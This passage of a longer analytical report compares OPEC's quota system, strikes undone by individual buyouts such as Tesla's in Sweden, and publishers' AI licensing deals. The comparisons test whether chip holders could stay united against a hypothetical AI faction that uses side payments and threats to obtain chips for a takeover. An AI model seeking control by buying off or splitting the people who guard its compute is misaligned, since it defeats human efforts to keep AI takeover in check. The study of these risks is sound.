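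Faction A can therefore avoid most of the trust problem by delivering goods first, such as the chip design in its letter. But those goods could lose their value after a takeover. If the sale raises the chance of a takeover from 10% to 11%, and the firm would lose 1,000 in a takeover, it should subtract 10 from the value of the offer. If the firm believes the takeover will happen whatever it does, it subtracts nothing, so Faction A gains by persuading holders that its victory is inevitable.

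Threats also lose force when the firm distrusts A, though not in the same way as promises. A threat influences the firm only if giving in makes the harm less likely. Suppose A threatens an attack that would cost the firm 50, and the firm sees a 60% chance of attack if it refuses and a 20% chance if it gives in. Giving in then reduces its expected loss by 20, so the threat influences the firm as much as a payment of 20 would. That is enough to sway the firm when L is 16, but not when L is 40. If the firm thinks A would be just as likely to attack after getting the chips, it gains nothing by giving in.

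A threat to punish the firm after a takeover has the same weakness as a promise to reward it then, because A would no longer need anything from the firm. An attack already under way is more persuasive. If A has shut down the firm's factory and offers to restart it before receiving any chips, the firm can confirm that the factory is running before it delivers them, although A might shut it down again.

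## OPEC: quotas, cheating and departures

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has set quotas for its members since 1982. Most members have exceeded them most of the time, and four have left since 2019. In the simplest cartel models, one breach ends the agreement for everyone, but OPEC has survived thousands of breaches. Economists disagree about whether it has restrained any member's output.

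### How OPEC sets and checks quotas

Iraq, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Venezuela founded OPEC in Baghdad in 1960. It now has 11 members and coordinates output with Russia and other producers through OPEC+, a wider group of 21 countries. OPEC decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

Each country's quota starts from a baseline, which is an estimate of how much it could produce (Al-Monitor, *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision*, 2026). If a country has a baseline of 4 million barrels a day and the group agrees to cut by 10%, its quota is 3.6 million. Smaller groups of members can also make their own agreements. Lee (2026) reported in *OPEC+ Countries Maintain Production Levels* that seven OPEC+ countries agreed on 31 October 2026 to keep their December output at September's level.

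Members have a reason to understate their production, so OPEC relies on the average of several outside firms' estimates. If a member exceeds its quota, OPEC+ asks it to produce less than its quota later, until it has made up the difference. In July 2024, OPEC's secretariat published how much three countries had overproduced in the first half of that year. Iraq had exceeded its quota by an average of almost 200,000 barrels a day, Kazakhstan by about 100,000 and Russia by 80,000. All three promised to make up the excess by September 2025, but Kazakhstan went even further over its quota in early 2025.

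A country can gain by overproducing even if it keeps such a promise, because it sells the oil now and gives up the sale later. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gets $80 today in exchange for a sale next year that is worth $72 to it today. The same rule would do little to help a front keep chips from faction A, which would already have the ones it needed.

### What cheating pays

A member's gain from cheating depends on its size. Suppose the world produces 100 million barrels a day at $80 each, and every extra 1% of supply lowers the price by 10%, because drivers and other producers cannot adjust quickly. One member has a quota of 3.4 million barrels a day but could produce 4.85 million. Saudi Arabia produces 10 million and could produce 12 million. The table ignores production costs.

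| What happens | Price | Member earns per day | Saudi Arabia earns per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to their quotas | $80 | $272 million | $800 million |
| The member produces all it can | $68 | $332 million | $684 million |
| Saudi Arabia responds with 2 million more barrels | $52 | $254 million | $629 million |

The member gains $60 million a day by cheating. If Saudi Arabia had added the same 1.45 million barrels, it would have lost about $17 million a day, because the lower price would have applied to three times as much oil. A large producer therefore has more reason to limit output than a small one, even without an agreement.

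Saudi Arabia's response leaves the member worse off than if it had kept to its quota, but it costs Saudi Arabia another $55 million a day and hurts every loyal member. The threat also works only while the price is this sensitive to supply. *Inscrutable OPEC?* (Smith 2003) models an oil market in which buyers and other producers adjust enough that an extra 1% of supply lowers the price by only about 1.3%. The member would then earn about $370 million a day even after the Saudi response, so the threat would not deter it.

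In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia cut its output to hold up the price of oil while other members produced too much. Its production fell from nearly 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to about 3.4 million in 1985. It then sold aggressively to win back customers. The price fell from about $30 a barrel in late 1985 to little more than $10 the following summer. Saudi Arabia produced over 40% more oil in 1986 than in 1985, but earned about a quarter less from it.

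OPEC agreed new quotas at the end of 1986. In a 1994 study cited by Smith, Griffin and Neilson found that Saudi Arabia followed a tit-for-tat strategy after the crash, punishing other members when they overproduced and rewarding them when they held back. This is gentler than a trigger strategy, in which the punishment for a breach is permanent. But members kept exceeding their quotas for the next two decades, so the punishment seems, at best, to have reduced cheating without ending it.

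### Does OPEC restrain output at all?

The political scientist Jeff Colgan argued in 2014 that there was no good evidence that OPEC was a cartel. He applied four tests, mostly to the period since 1982.

The first compared countries' output in the five years before and after they joined OPEC. A working cartel should slow its new members' output growth, but on average their output grew at almost the same rate after they joined as before.

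Colgan found that OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009, and all but two members did so more than 80% of the time. The nine main members produced an average of 10% more than they had agreed, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which was more than Libya's entire output in 2009. When members did stay within their quotas, the cause was often a strike or an accident.

Quotas can still have an effect when members cheat on this scale. A country that would produce 4.85 million barrels a day without a quota, but produces 3.8 million under a quota of 3.4 million, is both cheating and holding back. For the third test, Colgan therefore checked whether output changed when quotas did. For the nine main members as a group, changes in quotas explained at most 1.8% of the monthly variation in output. The link was statistically significant only in Libya and Algeria.

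The final test compared the depletion rates of 42 oil-producing countries over about 30 years. A country's depletion rate is the share of its proven reserves that it extracts each year. OPEC members depleted their reserves more slowly than other countries. But countries with large reserves per person have less need to extract oil quickly, and countries that are risky for investors find it harder to do so. Once Colgan accounted for these and a few other differences, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant (t = −0.76).

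If OPEC hardly affects output, its members need some other reason to belong. Colgan thought they gained prestige from the belief that they controlled the oil price. He estimated that an OPEC member had diplomatic representatives from about nine more countries than a similar oil producer outside the group. After Ecuador rejoined in 2007, it gained 18 embassies or consulates in five years. The correlation may have other causes, but a front could also give its members something valuable that they would lose by leaving, such as access to shared research. Faction A would then have to compensate them for losing it.

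The energy analyst Michael Levi, in *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?*, found Colgan's paper impressive but its conclusion too strong. Countries may join OPEC just when their output is about to rise sharply, so if growth stays the same after they join, OPEC may have held it back. Membership might also affect the investment climate. A government that has decided not to expand its oil industry has less reason to make the country attractive to investors, and Colgan would then be wrong, in his last test, to attribute the low output to the poor climate.

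Levi also objected to treating a statistically insignificant effect as no effect. If membership made no difference, chance alone would produce an estimate as low as Colgan's about 22% of the time. Levi said results like this give 70–75% confidence that OPEC matters, though he warned that their weight depends on one's prior beliefs. A government that OPEC might harm would be unwise to ignore it on those odds.

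Taken at face value, Colgan's figures imply that members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6% less than expected, a shortfall of 1.6 million barrels a day in 2009. In Levi and Colgan's *Does OPEC Matter?*, Colgan replied that this was less than 2% of the world market and would raise the price by a few per cent at most in the long run. He also doubted that countries such as Nigeria, Venezuela and Iraq were deliberately underinvesting, because their leaders kept saying they wanted to produce more and their governments needed the money. Levi answered that this argument did not cover OPEC's richer core members, and that an average over several decades could hide periods when the group held back much more.

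Both may be right about the 1.6 million barrels. Removing 2% of supply raises the price by about 2.6% at the long-run sensitivity in Smith's model, but by 20% at the short-run sensitivity in the table above. A group that could time such a cut well would have real power over the price for a few months, even if its average effect over 30 years were small.

Smith's paper, published a decade before Colgan's, helps explain why researchers have struggled to settle the matter. Competitive producers expand until the cost of one more barrel equals the price, while a cartel stops earlier and keeps the price above that cost. The gap should reveal a cartel, but it may be small. If Saudi Arabia, with its average market share of about 12%, exploited its market power perfectly, its price would be only about 19% above the cost of an extra barrel under Smith's assumptions. Estimates of that cost are typically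 uncertain by about 50%. By his formula, a standard test would detect the market power about 10% of the time, and would wrongly detect it 5% of the time if there were none.

Smith therefore tried a test that needs no cost data. He looked at how often one producer's output moved in the opposite direction from the rest of its group's. Among competitive producers, this should happen about half the time, by chance. In a cartel that ran smoothly, it should happen more often, because the cartel would keep moving production to whichever member could produce most cheaply. In a cartel where every change requires difficult negotiations, it might happen less than half the time, because members find it easier to agree that everyone should cut than that one should cut so another can grow.

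He found strong evidence that OPEC members cooperated, and signs that the quota system had made negotiations harder. OPEC had revised its quotas only about once every eight months. He did not find strong evidence that Saudi Arabia acted as the dominant producer.

Smith and Colgan asked different questions, so their findings can both be true. OPEC members may watch one another and coordinate changes in output without producing much less than they otherwise would. Colgan's tests did not use cost estimates, so Smith's calculation does not apply to them directly, but those tests too could have missed a moderate effect. OPEC is better evidence that a coalition can keep meeting for decades despite constant cheating than that it can keep a resource off the market, which a front formed to prevent a disaster would need to do.

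### Building capacity to win a bigger quota

Basing quotas on capacity gives members a reason to build more of it. Suppose five members can each produce 4 million barrels a day and share a total quota of 14 million in proportion to capacity. Each gets 2.8 million. If one expands its capacity to 5 million, its quota rises to 3.33 million and the others' quotas fall to 2.67 million each. If the others then expand by the same amount, every quota returns to 2.8 million, and each member has paid for another million barrels a day of capacity it is not allowed to use.

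That idle capacity makes the agreement more fragile, because every member can cheat on a larger scale. (It also lets members punish one another more severely, as Saudi Arabia did.) A united front would have the same problem if it based quotas on the size of chip factories. Firms would build more factories to win larger quotas, and faction A would have more to gain by persuading a firm to defect.

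Fixed quotas would remove this incentive, but a member that grew faster than the others would become increasingly unhappy with its share. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had this complaint for years. In July 2021, it held up an OPEC+ agreement until the group raised its baseline from about 3.2 million to 3.5 million barrels a day, which showed other members what they could gain by blocking a deal.

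### Why the UAE left

On 28 April 2026, the UAE announced that it would leave OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May. Its quota was about 3.4 million barrels a day and its capacity about 4.85 million, so the quota required it to leave about 30% of its capacity idle. Selling the unused 1.45 million barrels a day at $80 each would bring in more than $40 billion a year before costs, if the UAE could sell them without lowering the price.

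The UAE's departure initially shocked markets, but Atkinson (2026), in *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit*, wrote that years of growing tension had signalled it. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had quarrelled over how much the UAE should produce. They also had different incentives to hold back oil for later. A country that has paid for new capacity and expects world oil demand to peak would rather sell now than save its oil for a smaller market.

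After leaving OPEC, the UAE could produce as much as it liked while the remaining members continued to limit their output, like the firm that leaves a cartel of five in the Cournot example. But unlike a firm that secretly cheats, the UAE gave up its vote on the others' quotas and any prestige that membership had brought.

The UAE's exit could have been a good test of whether OPEC restrains output, because the country's production should have risen quickly after 1 May if the quota had been holding it back. But the war between the United States and Iran has disrupted oil exports from the Gulf, so blocked shipping could explain flat output, and the end of the war could explain a later rise. The war also affects the oil price, which makes it just as hard to measure what the exit cost the remaining members.

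### An outsider that wanted members to leave

The UAE seems to have had enough reason to leave without a side payment, but an outside power has encouraged other members to leave. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration urged Venezuela and Iraq to consider it, according to Reuters' *US pushed Venezuela, Iraq to consider leaving OPEC, sources say* (2026). US officials wanted more oil production and investment in both countries and worried that OPEC's limits would hinder this. Reuters cited ten unnamed people familiar with the matter.

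The United States had great leverage over Venezuela and Iraq. It has controlled Venezuela's access to state funds since it removed President Nicolás Maduro in January, and Iraq's oil revenue passes through an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The administration stopped Venezuela from paying its OPEC membership fee. Ya Libnan's *US pushed Venezuela and Iraq to leave OPEC* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters report, puts the fee at about €2.8 million a year for every member. The move was mainly symbolic, because the fee is tiny beside Venezuela's oil revenue and OPEC can choose to ignore unpaid fees.

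The evidence for a side payment is stronger in Iraq. ExxonMobil and Chevron, both US companies, were planning major investments there while US officials were encouraging the prime minister, Ali al-Zaidi, to leave OPEC. But the people who spoke to Reuters did not describe the investments as a reward for leaving. The State Department said its talks with Iraq were about energy infrastructure, not OPEC, but acknowledged that lower-level officials might have raised the subject with Venezuela.

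Neither Venezuela nor Iraq has left OPEC. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, persuaded the Trump administration to stop pressing Venezuela. Iraq's oil ministry convinced al-Zaidi to stay and ask for a larger quota. A united front might likewise send its most powerful member to bargain with the outsider, or give the targeted member better terms. If every member learns that an outside offer can win it a bigger quota, the second defense would require many more concessions.

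### Iraq's threat and the capacity dispute

Iraq was already asking for a higher quota in June 2026, when an oil ministry official said the country would have to consider all its options if OPEC did not raise it significantly, according to Reuters' *Iraq to consider all options if OPEC quota is not raised* (2026). Other sources said officials had considered leaving but planned to stay. The following month, al-Zaidi publicly pressed for what he called a fair share, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Iraq's Al Zaidi says Baghdad needs 'fair share' from Opec*.

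OPEC+ hired consultants to carry out its first review of members' capacity, hoping that independent figures would make it easier to set quotas for 2027. The preliminary findings put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq and Kazakhstan both said their figures were too low. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Mohsen al-Mandalawi, said the country was seeking a quota of 5.9 million, a million barrels a day above the consultants' estimate.

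On 26 November, Iraqi officials discussed suspending Iraq's OPEC membership if the group kept refusing to raise its quota, then called Saudi officials to press for an increase. The Saudis refused, according to a senior Iraqi official quoted in Ya Libnan's *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership* (2026). Three days later, Iraq held up the capacity review at the OPEC+ meeting. The group kept its existing targets, which delegates said would apply for the first quarter of 2027, but its statement did not list the quotas as usual. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) reported in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* that some members wanted further talks with the consultants by the end of March. The group plans to use the review's findings to set targets at its next meeting in June 2027, or earlier if the market allows.

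On 30 November, Reuters reported that Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving OPEC. The oil ministry denied the report the same day and called its position on the review "purely technical". It also denied that any country had pressed Iraq to leave. The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said that OPEC was not breaking up. *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (Lee, 2026) was still reporting the ministry's denial on 2 December.

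Iraqi officials disagree about OPEC membership. Some think that OPEC's limits stop the country from making full use of its growing capacity. Others, including officials in the oil ministry and the state oil marketing company, think that membership gives Iraq influence and supports the price. An outsider trying to split a coalition of states can therefore look for officials who already want to leave and strengthen their case, without having to win over a whole government.

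The review also shows the limits of independent auditing. The auditors could estimate Iraq's capacity, but Iraq had a strong reason to reject an estimate that determined its share, and the consensus rule allowed it to delay the decision. A front could ask members to accept an auditor's method before they know the results, when they would have less reason to object. A member that expected to do badly might still refuse to join.

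### Where the analogy fails

OPEC sells to refiners worldwide, and most of them have nothing to gain by paying a particular member to leave, because an extra barrel lowers the price for every buyer and each would rather let someone else pay for it. Faction A would gain far more from a chip firm's defection, because it could keep the extra chips away from its rivals. The United States is more like faction A, but it is now the world's largest oil producer and competes with OPEC for customers. The United States also had political leverage over Iraq and Venezuela that an AI faction might lack.

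Oil from one country can usually replace oil from another, so OPEC could lose the UAE and carry on with 11 members. OPEC's record is therefore a better guide to a large group of electricity suppliers than to a front that depends on ASML.

Most importantly, cheating on an oil quota lowers the price without endangering anyone's survival. OPEC members could exceed their quotas by 10% for decades and still meet each year to negotiate new ones. Even the price war of 1986 ended in another agreement. If one firm's chip sales allowed faction A to take over, the other holders would have no chance to negotiate again.

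## Unions and publishers facing individual offers

Unlike most of OPEC's customers, an employer facing a strike often has a reason to pay individual members to leave the strike, because each worker who signs separately helps keep the business running and weakens the remaining strikers. Several rival AI companies have also made separate offers to publishers for their archives. Unions and publishers therefore resemble the five holders more closely than OPEC does.

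### Why workers may not support a union that helps them

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people may not contribute to a group effort that benefits them all. A pay rise won by a union usually goes to everyone in the workplace, including those who never joined. Suppose 1,000 workers each pay 300 a year in dues, and their union wins each of them an extra 1,000 a year. If one worker stops paying, the union has 0.1% less money. If the pay rise shrinks in proportion, that worker loses 1 a year in pay and saves 300 in dues. Every worker can make the same calculation, even if they all want the union to succeed.

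In a group of three, a worker who stopped paying would cut the union's money by a third and lose 333, so paying would be worthwhile. Olson thought that small groups could often act together for this reason, while large ones needed "selective incentives", his term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. By this reasoning, three makers of computer memory might support a front out of self-interest, but a union with thousands of technicians would need selective incentives.

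Unions use several incentives of this kind. Some have negotiated contracts that make membership a condition of the job. Others provide insurance or legal help that only members can use. Strike pay makes it cheaper to stay on strike, and colleagues may stop speaking to workers who cross a picket line.

Olson was struck by how readily American workers voted for compulsory union membership. A 1947 law required a ballot before a union could impose it, and unions won about 97% of the roughly 46,000 ballots held before Congress dropped the requirement in 1951. Yet Olson observed that over 90% of members typically skipped union meetings. He thought the two facts were consistent, because a worker may not want to contribute alone but may be glad to contribute if everybody else has to. The holders might likewise accept bonds if every other holder had to accept them too.

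When workers can no longer be made to pay a union, how many stop paying depends on whether they had chosen to join. In 2018, the US Supreme Court stopped public-sector unions from charging fees to workers who had not joined. AFSCME, one of the largest of these unions, had about 112,000 fee payers in 2017 and about 2,200 a year later. But it kept the great majority of its members, even though they could have left and still had the union bargain for them. In the private sector, some states have laws that let workers in unionised workplaces refuse to pay the union. Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2022), in *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting*, estimated that these laws reduced the share of workers in unions by about 4 percentage points within five years.

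In Sweden, unions run most of the unemployment insurance funds, and many workers join the union and the fund together. After the government sharply raised the funds' fees in 2007, union membership fell from 77% of employees in 2006 to 71% in 2008. Workers could always join a fund without joining the union, so habit and social expectation were probably keeping some of them in the union. But the higher fees were enough to make about one member in thirteen leave within two years.

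All these figures are about paying dues, which take a small part of a worker's wage. A strike costs a worker much more, and the employer can increase the temptation to break it.

### Laws against going around the union

Some countries limit what an employer may offer individual workers. These laws are the closest precedent for a ban on side payments.

From 1937, the J.I. Case Company offered each employee at its plant in Rock Island, Illinois, the same one-year contract. It promised a set rate of pay, hospital facilities and work as steady as conditions allowed. About 75% of the employees signed, and nobody claimed that the company had forced them to. In 1941, a union asked to represent the workers and won an election. The company then refused to bargain over anything in the individual contracts until they expired.

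In *J.I. Case v. NLRB* (1944), the US Supreme Court held that individual contracts could not delay collective bargaining or take away anything the union won. The Court was also suspicious of contracts that gave a worker more than the group got, because such favours often undermined some other standard that protected everyone. It called these favours "a fruitful way of interfering with organization and choice of representatives". Workers who expected to do better alone could vote against the union, but had to accept the majority's decision. The Court did not rule out every individual advantage, and a union could agree to leave some matters to individual bargaining.

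A British case began with a more obvious side payment. The editor of the *Daily Mail* told the newspaper's journalists in a letter that it would no longer recognise their union. According to Thompsons' *Wilson v UK [2002] IRLR 568*, an account by the law firm that represented the journalist Dave Wilson, he offered a 4.5% pay rise to all who signed new contracts giving up collectively agreed terms. Wilson's case reached the European Court of Human Rights alongside that of Terence Palmer and other members of a transport union.

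The European Court of Human Rights decided both cases in *Wilson, National Union of Journalists and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002). It accepted that Britain did not have to make employers bargain with unions, as XpertHR's *Trade Unions* explains. But it found that workers had a right to have a union protect their interests, and that this right was illusory if employers could pay them to give it up. By allowing such payments, Britain had violated the workers' freedom of association. In 2004, Parliament banned offers to union members that would take their terms of employment out of collective bargaining.

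The UK Supreme Court first interpreted that ban in a case about Kostal, a manufacturer that had recognised the union Unite in February 2015. Annual pay talks began that October, according to the court's judgment, *Kostal UK Ltd (Respondent) v Dunkley and others (Appellants)* (2021). After Unite's members rejected the company's offer, Kostal made the same offer to each employee by letter in December, and said that anyone who refused would lose the Christmas bonus. The bonus was £270, according to HRreview's *Supreme Court hands down landmark ruling on collective bargaining*. In January, Kostal wrote again to those who had not accepted and warned that they could lose their jobs.

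Deloitte reports that over 97% of employees had accepted one of the two offers by November 2016. Unite then signed a collective agreement on similar terms. The 97% includes people who had never joined the union, so it does not show how many members changed their minds. Still, workers had rejected the deal as a group, and nearly all employees accepted it when they had to respond individually.

Dunkley and 56 other members of Unite sued, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in their favour in October 2021. The majority held that an employer may make direct offers only after it has completed the agreed bargaining procedure, as the UKSC Blog explains. Two of the five justices reached the same result by reading the law differently, according to Scottish Legal News' *UKSC*. The barristers who represented Kostal emphasise in Devereux Chambers' *Kostal v Dunkley* (2021) that the ruling does not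 give unions a veto. If talks fail, the employer can still approach workers one by one.

A united front that copied this rule would only delay faction A's private letters. The faction could sit through the talks, reject every proposal and then write to the smaller chip firm. A front formed to prevent a disaster would need a ban on private offers that continued after the talks failed.

The American and British remedies also differ. In *J.I. Case*, the Court held that the individual contracts had no force wherever they conflicted with collective bargaining, while British law makes the employer pay the workers. According to the law firm TLT, each affected worker can claim over £4,000 for each unlawful offer, so someone who received both of Kostal's letters could claim about 30 times the Christmas bonus. This penalizes the party making the offer, whereas the bonds that holders might post would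 penalize the member that accepted it.

Fining the briber has the advantage that members don't have to put up money and risk losing it through a wrongful conviction. But someone has to be able to collect the fine. Kostal and the *Daily Mail* had premises and bank accounts in a country whose courts they could not ignore. An AI faction might have no known assets, and even if it had some, it might treat a fine as a small addition to the price of the chips.

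The rulings were also slow. The final decision against Kostal came almost six years after its first letter. Wilson's case took 12 years, and the Committee of Ministers' *Resolution CM/ResDH(2011)1831* (2011), on how Britain had carried out the judgment, came nine years after that. A late ruling can still benefit workers who sell their labour every year, but holders whose leverage is falling might have none left by the time they won.

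Most importantly, each ban depends on a state with authority over both the employer and the workers. A front that included governments would have no such authority over it, and a national court would have little power over a foreign member that defected. Even in the British case, it took an international court to find that the state had failed to protect the workers, and that court relied on Britain to change its own law.

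### The Swedish strike against Tesla

Sweden has one of the world's strongest union movements, but no law requires employers to sign collective agreements, and the system relies mostly on norms. According to Social Europe, collective agreements cover 98% of blue-collar workers in firms with around 400 employees, which is about the size of Tesla's workforce in Sweden.

The toy retailer Toys R Us refused to sign a collective agreement in 1995 but gave in after a three-month strike and sympathy action by other unions, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla strike* recounts. On 27 October 2023, the union IF Metall called a strike with the same demand, and about 40 mechanics at Tesla's workshops walked out. It is the only strike Tesla has faced anywhere.

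Many of their colleagues stayed at work. Roughly 40% of union members did not join the strike, according to Social Europe. InsideEVs' *Tesla Employees In Sweden Refuse To Join Strike* says that most members kept working, but its source is a Tesla owners' club. A clear majority of all mechanics, including non-members, worked. In May 2024, IF Metall had about 44 people on strike, roughly a third of Tesla's mechanics in Sweden, according to WageIndicator's *Sweden* (2024). About 80 people were on strike at its height.

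Support from other unions gave the strike far more effect than the number of strikers would suggest. Dockworkers, electricians and cleaners were among the first to join the boycott, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. Eventually, 14 unions from four countries took part. Their members refused to unload Teslas at Nordic ports, deliver the company's post, collect its waste or repair its charging stations. Tesla sued the postal company, the transport agency and electricity network operators that refused to connect its chargers. By August 2026, it had lost every case except one, which was still before Sweden's Supreme Court.

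Tesla found substitutes for most of what the unions withheld. It brought in workers from its workshops in at least 14 European countries, carried cars into Sweden by lorry and passenger ferry, and moved production of a safety component from a blockaded Swedish factory to a plant abroad. The blockade did slow the growth of its charging network, and when the blockade ended, Tesla said that 250 chargers could open. But Swedish sales in May 2026 were 71% higher than a year earlier, according to the trade newsletter EVwire. A single month's growth is weak evidence of how many sales Tesla lost to the strike, but the company was clearly not close to leaving Sweden.

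The holders would face this problem of substitutes at every step of the chip supply chain. Fourteen unions could not stop Tesla by withholding services it could get elsewhere. The chargers were harder to replace because each had to connect to the local electricity network.

#### How the strike ended

Holding out became harder over time. IF Metall had raised strike pay to 130% of the mechanics' wages, so at first a striker earned more than a colleague who worked. But EVwire reported that strike pay is tax-free under Swedish law, so it does not count towards pensions, sickness benefit or unemployment insurance. The union tried to solve this by treating the pay as taxable income, but the authorities rejected this and reversed two years of contributions. IF Metall also went from requiring no picket duty to requiring 40 hours a week.

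The number of Tesla strikers in Stockholm fell from 21 at the start of 2026 to nine in May (Alvarez, 2026, *IF Metall union's Tesla strike in Stockholm drops to just nine people*). IF Metall then tried what Swedish newspapers called a yo-yo strike. It planned to send strikers back to work and call them out again at short notice, so that Tesla could not plan its staffing. When 17 of them turned up for work, Tesla sent them home on full pay, EVwire reported.

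Tesla also began paying strikers to resign. According to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026), Radio Sweden reported that each received about 18 months' wages, or just under 640,000 kronor (roughly €58,000). The report put the number of people at 80, which would make the total about 51 million kronor. Eighty looks too high for the final round of offers, because far fewer people were still on strike by then. Tesla's contracts had confidentiality clauses, so the exact terms are hard to check.

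A striker who expected to find another job at the same wage had little financial reason to refuse. If the strike lasts n more months, staying on strike pays 1.3n months' wages, while leaving pays 18 + n. Ignoring tax and pensions, staying therefore pays more only if the strike lasts more than another five years. IF Metall's strike pay made it affordable to keep striking, but the union had nothing to match a payment for stopping.

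Simon Petersson, IF Metall's chief negotiator, said in Dagens Arbete's *Simon Petersson om den kritiserade jojo-strejken* (2026) that a few members had taken buyouts earlier in the dispute, and that the union had listed such deals as a risk before the yo-yo strike. He was still surprised by the speed of the buyouts, which Tesla began offering on a large scale in Malmö during the summer. He told his staff to inform the other strikers about them, and now suspects that the news led more strikers to leave.

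A striking mechanic's account in Dagens Arbete's *Tesla köpte ut strejkare* (2026) fits that suspicion. When Tesla called, the mechanic believed the strike was fully under way and said no. The mechanic then called a union official, learned that the others had already left, and signed, because one person could not keep a strike going.

The mechanic seems to have refused on the assumption that nothing had changed for the others, and to have given in once that proved false. In theory, this kind of belief makes private offers less effective. A front would face the same dilemma whenever a member left. If it told the others, they might rush to leave too, and if it hid the news, they would have little reason to trust it later.

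By 12 August 2026, four strikers remained in Stockholm and Uppsala, according to Alvarez (2026) in *IF Metall's Tesla Sweden strike down to last four strikers*. The next day, IF Metall said that Tesla had bought out all of the union's striking members (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Nesten tre år lang streik mot Tesla i Sverige er over*). The strike formally ended on 19 August, after 1,027 days, without a collective agreement. The other unions withdrew their sympathy action.

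Mikael Hansson, a legal scholar at Uppsala University, told Dagens Arbete that offering strikers money might have violated their freedom of association. But a court would need a member whose rights Tesla had infringed, and IF Metall would find it much harder to bring a case without the cooperation of someone who had been paid. The mechanic in the newspaper's report was sad about the outcome but satisfied with the settlement. Any ban on side payments that relied on complaints from recipients would face the same difficulty.

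Tesla's share of responsibility for the defeat is debatable. In *Tesla-streiken er over. Forbundsleder tar selvkritikk* (Slørdal, 2026), IF Metall's president, Marie Nilsson, said the union should have started organising when Tesla arrived in 2013. She said she understood the members who took the money, because returning to work after so long would have been hard. German Bender, a researcher at the Stockholm School of Economics who wrote a book about the strike, was not surprised that it failed, but was surprised that the union had partly caused the failure.

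Bender had also studied Tesla's methods in other countries. *Tesla versus national models* (2026), by Bender, Greer and colleagues, describes an employer whose opposition to unions is part of how it manages people, and which might make such methods normal elsewhere. An employer like that may spend more to avoid an agreement than the agreement would cost it. This is worrying for a united front, since an AI faction might value control over chips far above their market price. But Tesla could wait almost three years before making its large-scale offers, and a faction in an urgent contest might not have that long.

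### Publishers and rival AI companies

Tesla was the only buyer in its dispute, but news and book publishers have had several. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and others have all wanted text to train their models or help them answer questions. In most countries, competition law forbids publishers from simply agreeing on a price. In the United States, a bill that would have let news publishers bargain collectively with large technology companies failed to pass despite several attempts.

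Most of the large publishers therefore made their own decisions. The table lists some of the main licences, with the prices reported by the press or the companies.

| Date | Seller and buyer | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Associated Press and OpenAI | Access to part of the news archive, price undisclosed |
| December 2023 | Axel Springer and OpenAI | Tens of millions of euros over several years |
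| May 2024 | News Corp and OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| May 2024 | Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI | At least $16 million a year |
| November 2024 | HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 per book for three years, shared equally with the author |
| May 2025 | *New York Times* and Amazon | $20–25 million a year |

The *New York Times* had also negotiated with OpenAI, but the talks failed and it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It spent $10.8 million on the litigation in 2024. Its later deal with Amazon shows that a publisher can hold out against one AI company while selling to another. News Corp similarly licensed its articles to OpenAI, then had two of its subsidiaries sue Perplexity, an AI search company, in October 2024.

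HarperCollins left the decision to each author, so writers got individual offers of $2,500 per book. An author who refused could expect little effect on Microsoft, which could license thousands of other books. This is Olson's problem again, except that an author who joined a boycott would give up a payment instead of paying dues.

#### Attempts to bargain together

Denmark's news publishers have come closest to a united front. In 2021 they set up a joint organisation to negotiate with technology companies, and nearly all of the Danish press belongs to it. The country is small, the publishers know one another, and a European copyright directive gives them rights they can pool. But the small language weakens their threat to withhold news, because an AI company could do without Danish news more easily than without news in English.

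Elsewhere, collective licences have mostly supplemented individual deals. In 2024, the Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing body, extended its corporate licences to cover some internal uses of AI. In 2025, British licensing bodies announced a collective licence for AI training, intended mainly for publishers and authors who could not negotiate their own. In September 2025, Reddit, Yahoo, the publisher People Inc. and others backed a standard called Really Simple Licensing, which lets websites state their price to AI companies in machine-readable form. A related collective was to negotiate for its members, much as music societies do for songwriters. At the launch, no major AI company had agreed to pay through it.

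In February 2026, Microsoft opened a marketplace where publishers set their own terms and are paid according to use. It makes selling easier for small publishers, but it leaves them competing with one another on price, and the buyer runs the marketplace.

The largest collective payment came from a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic for downloading millions of books from pirate websites. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was lawful, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. He then let three authors represent everyone whose books were in certain pirate collections. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval that September.

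A class action of this kind reverses Olson's problem, because copyright owners belong to the group unless they opt out. The defendant also needs a judge's approval to settle with the class. The owners did not have to trust one another or resist separate offers. But like the bans on direct offers to workers, this protection came from a state whose courts Anthropic had to obey. The case also concerned past piracy, so it gave copyright owners no continuing power to withhold their books.

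#### Whether early deals hurt those who held out

An early deal can weaken other publishers' bargaining positions because archives are partial substitutes for one another. Suppose n similar archives are worth 100 times the square root of n to an AI company. The first archive is then worth 100, the fourth adds about 27 and the tenth adds about 16. A publisher that holds out while nine others sell therefore loses most of its leverage, even though its own archive is as good as before.

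The reported prices do not show such a fall. In January 2024, *The Information* reported that OpenAI was offering some publishers $1 million to $5 million a year. Four months later, News Corp got about $50 million a year, and the *Times* got at least $20 million from Amazon in 2025. These figures are hard to compare because News Corp and the *Times* are much larger than most publishers and the licences cover different uses. Still, the biggest publishers that waited apparently got far more than the early offers.

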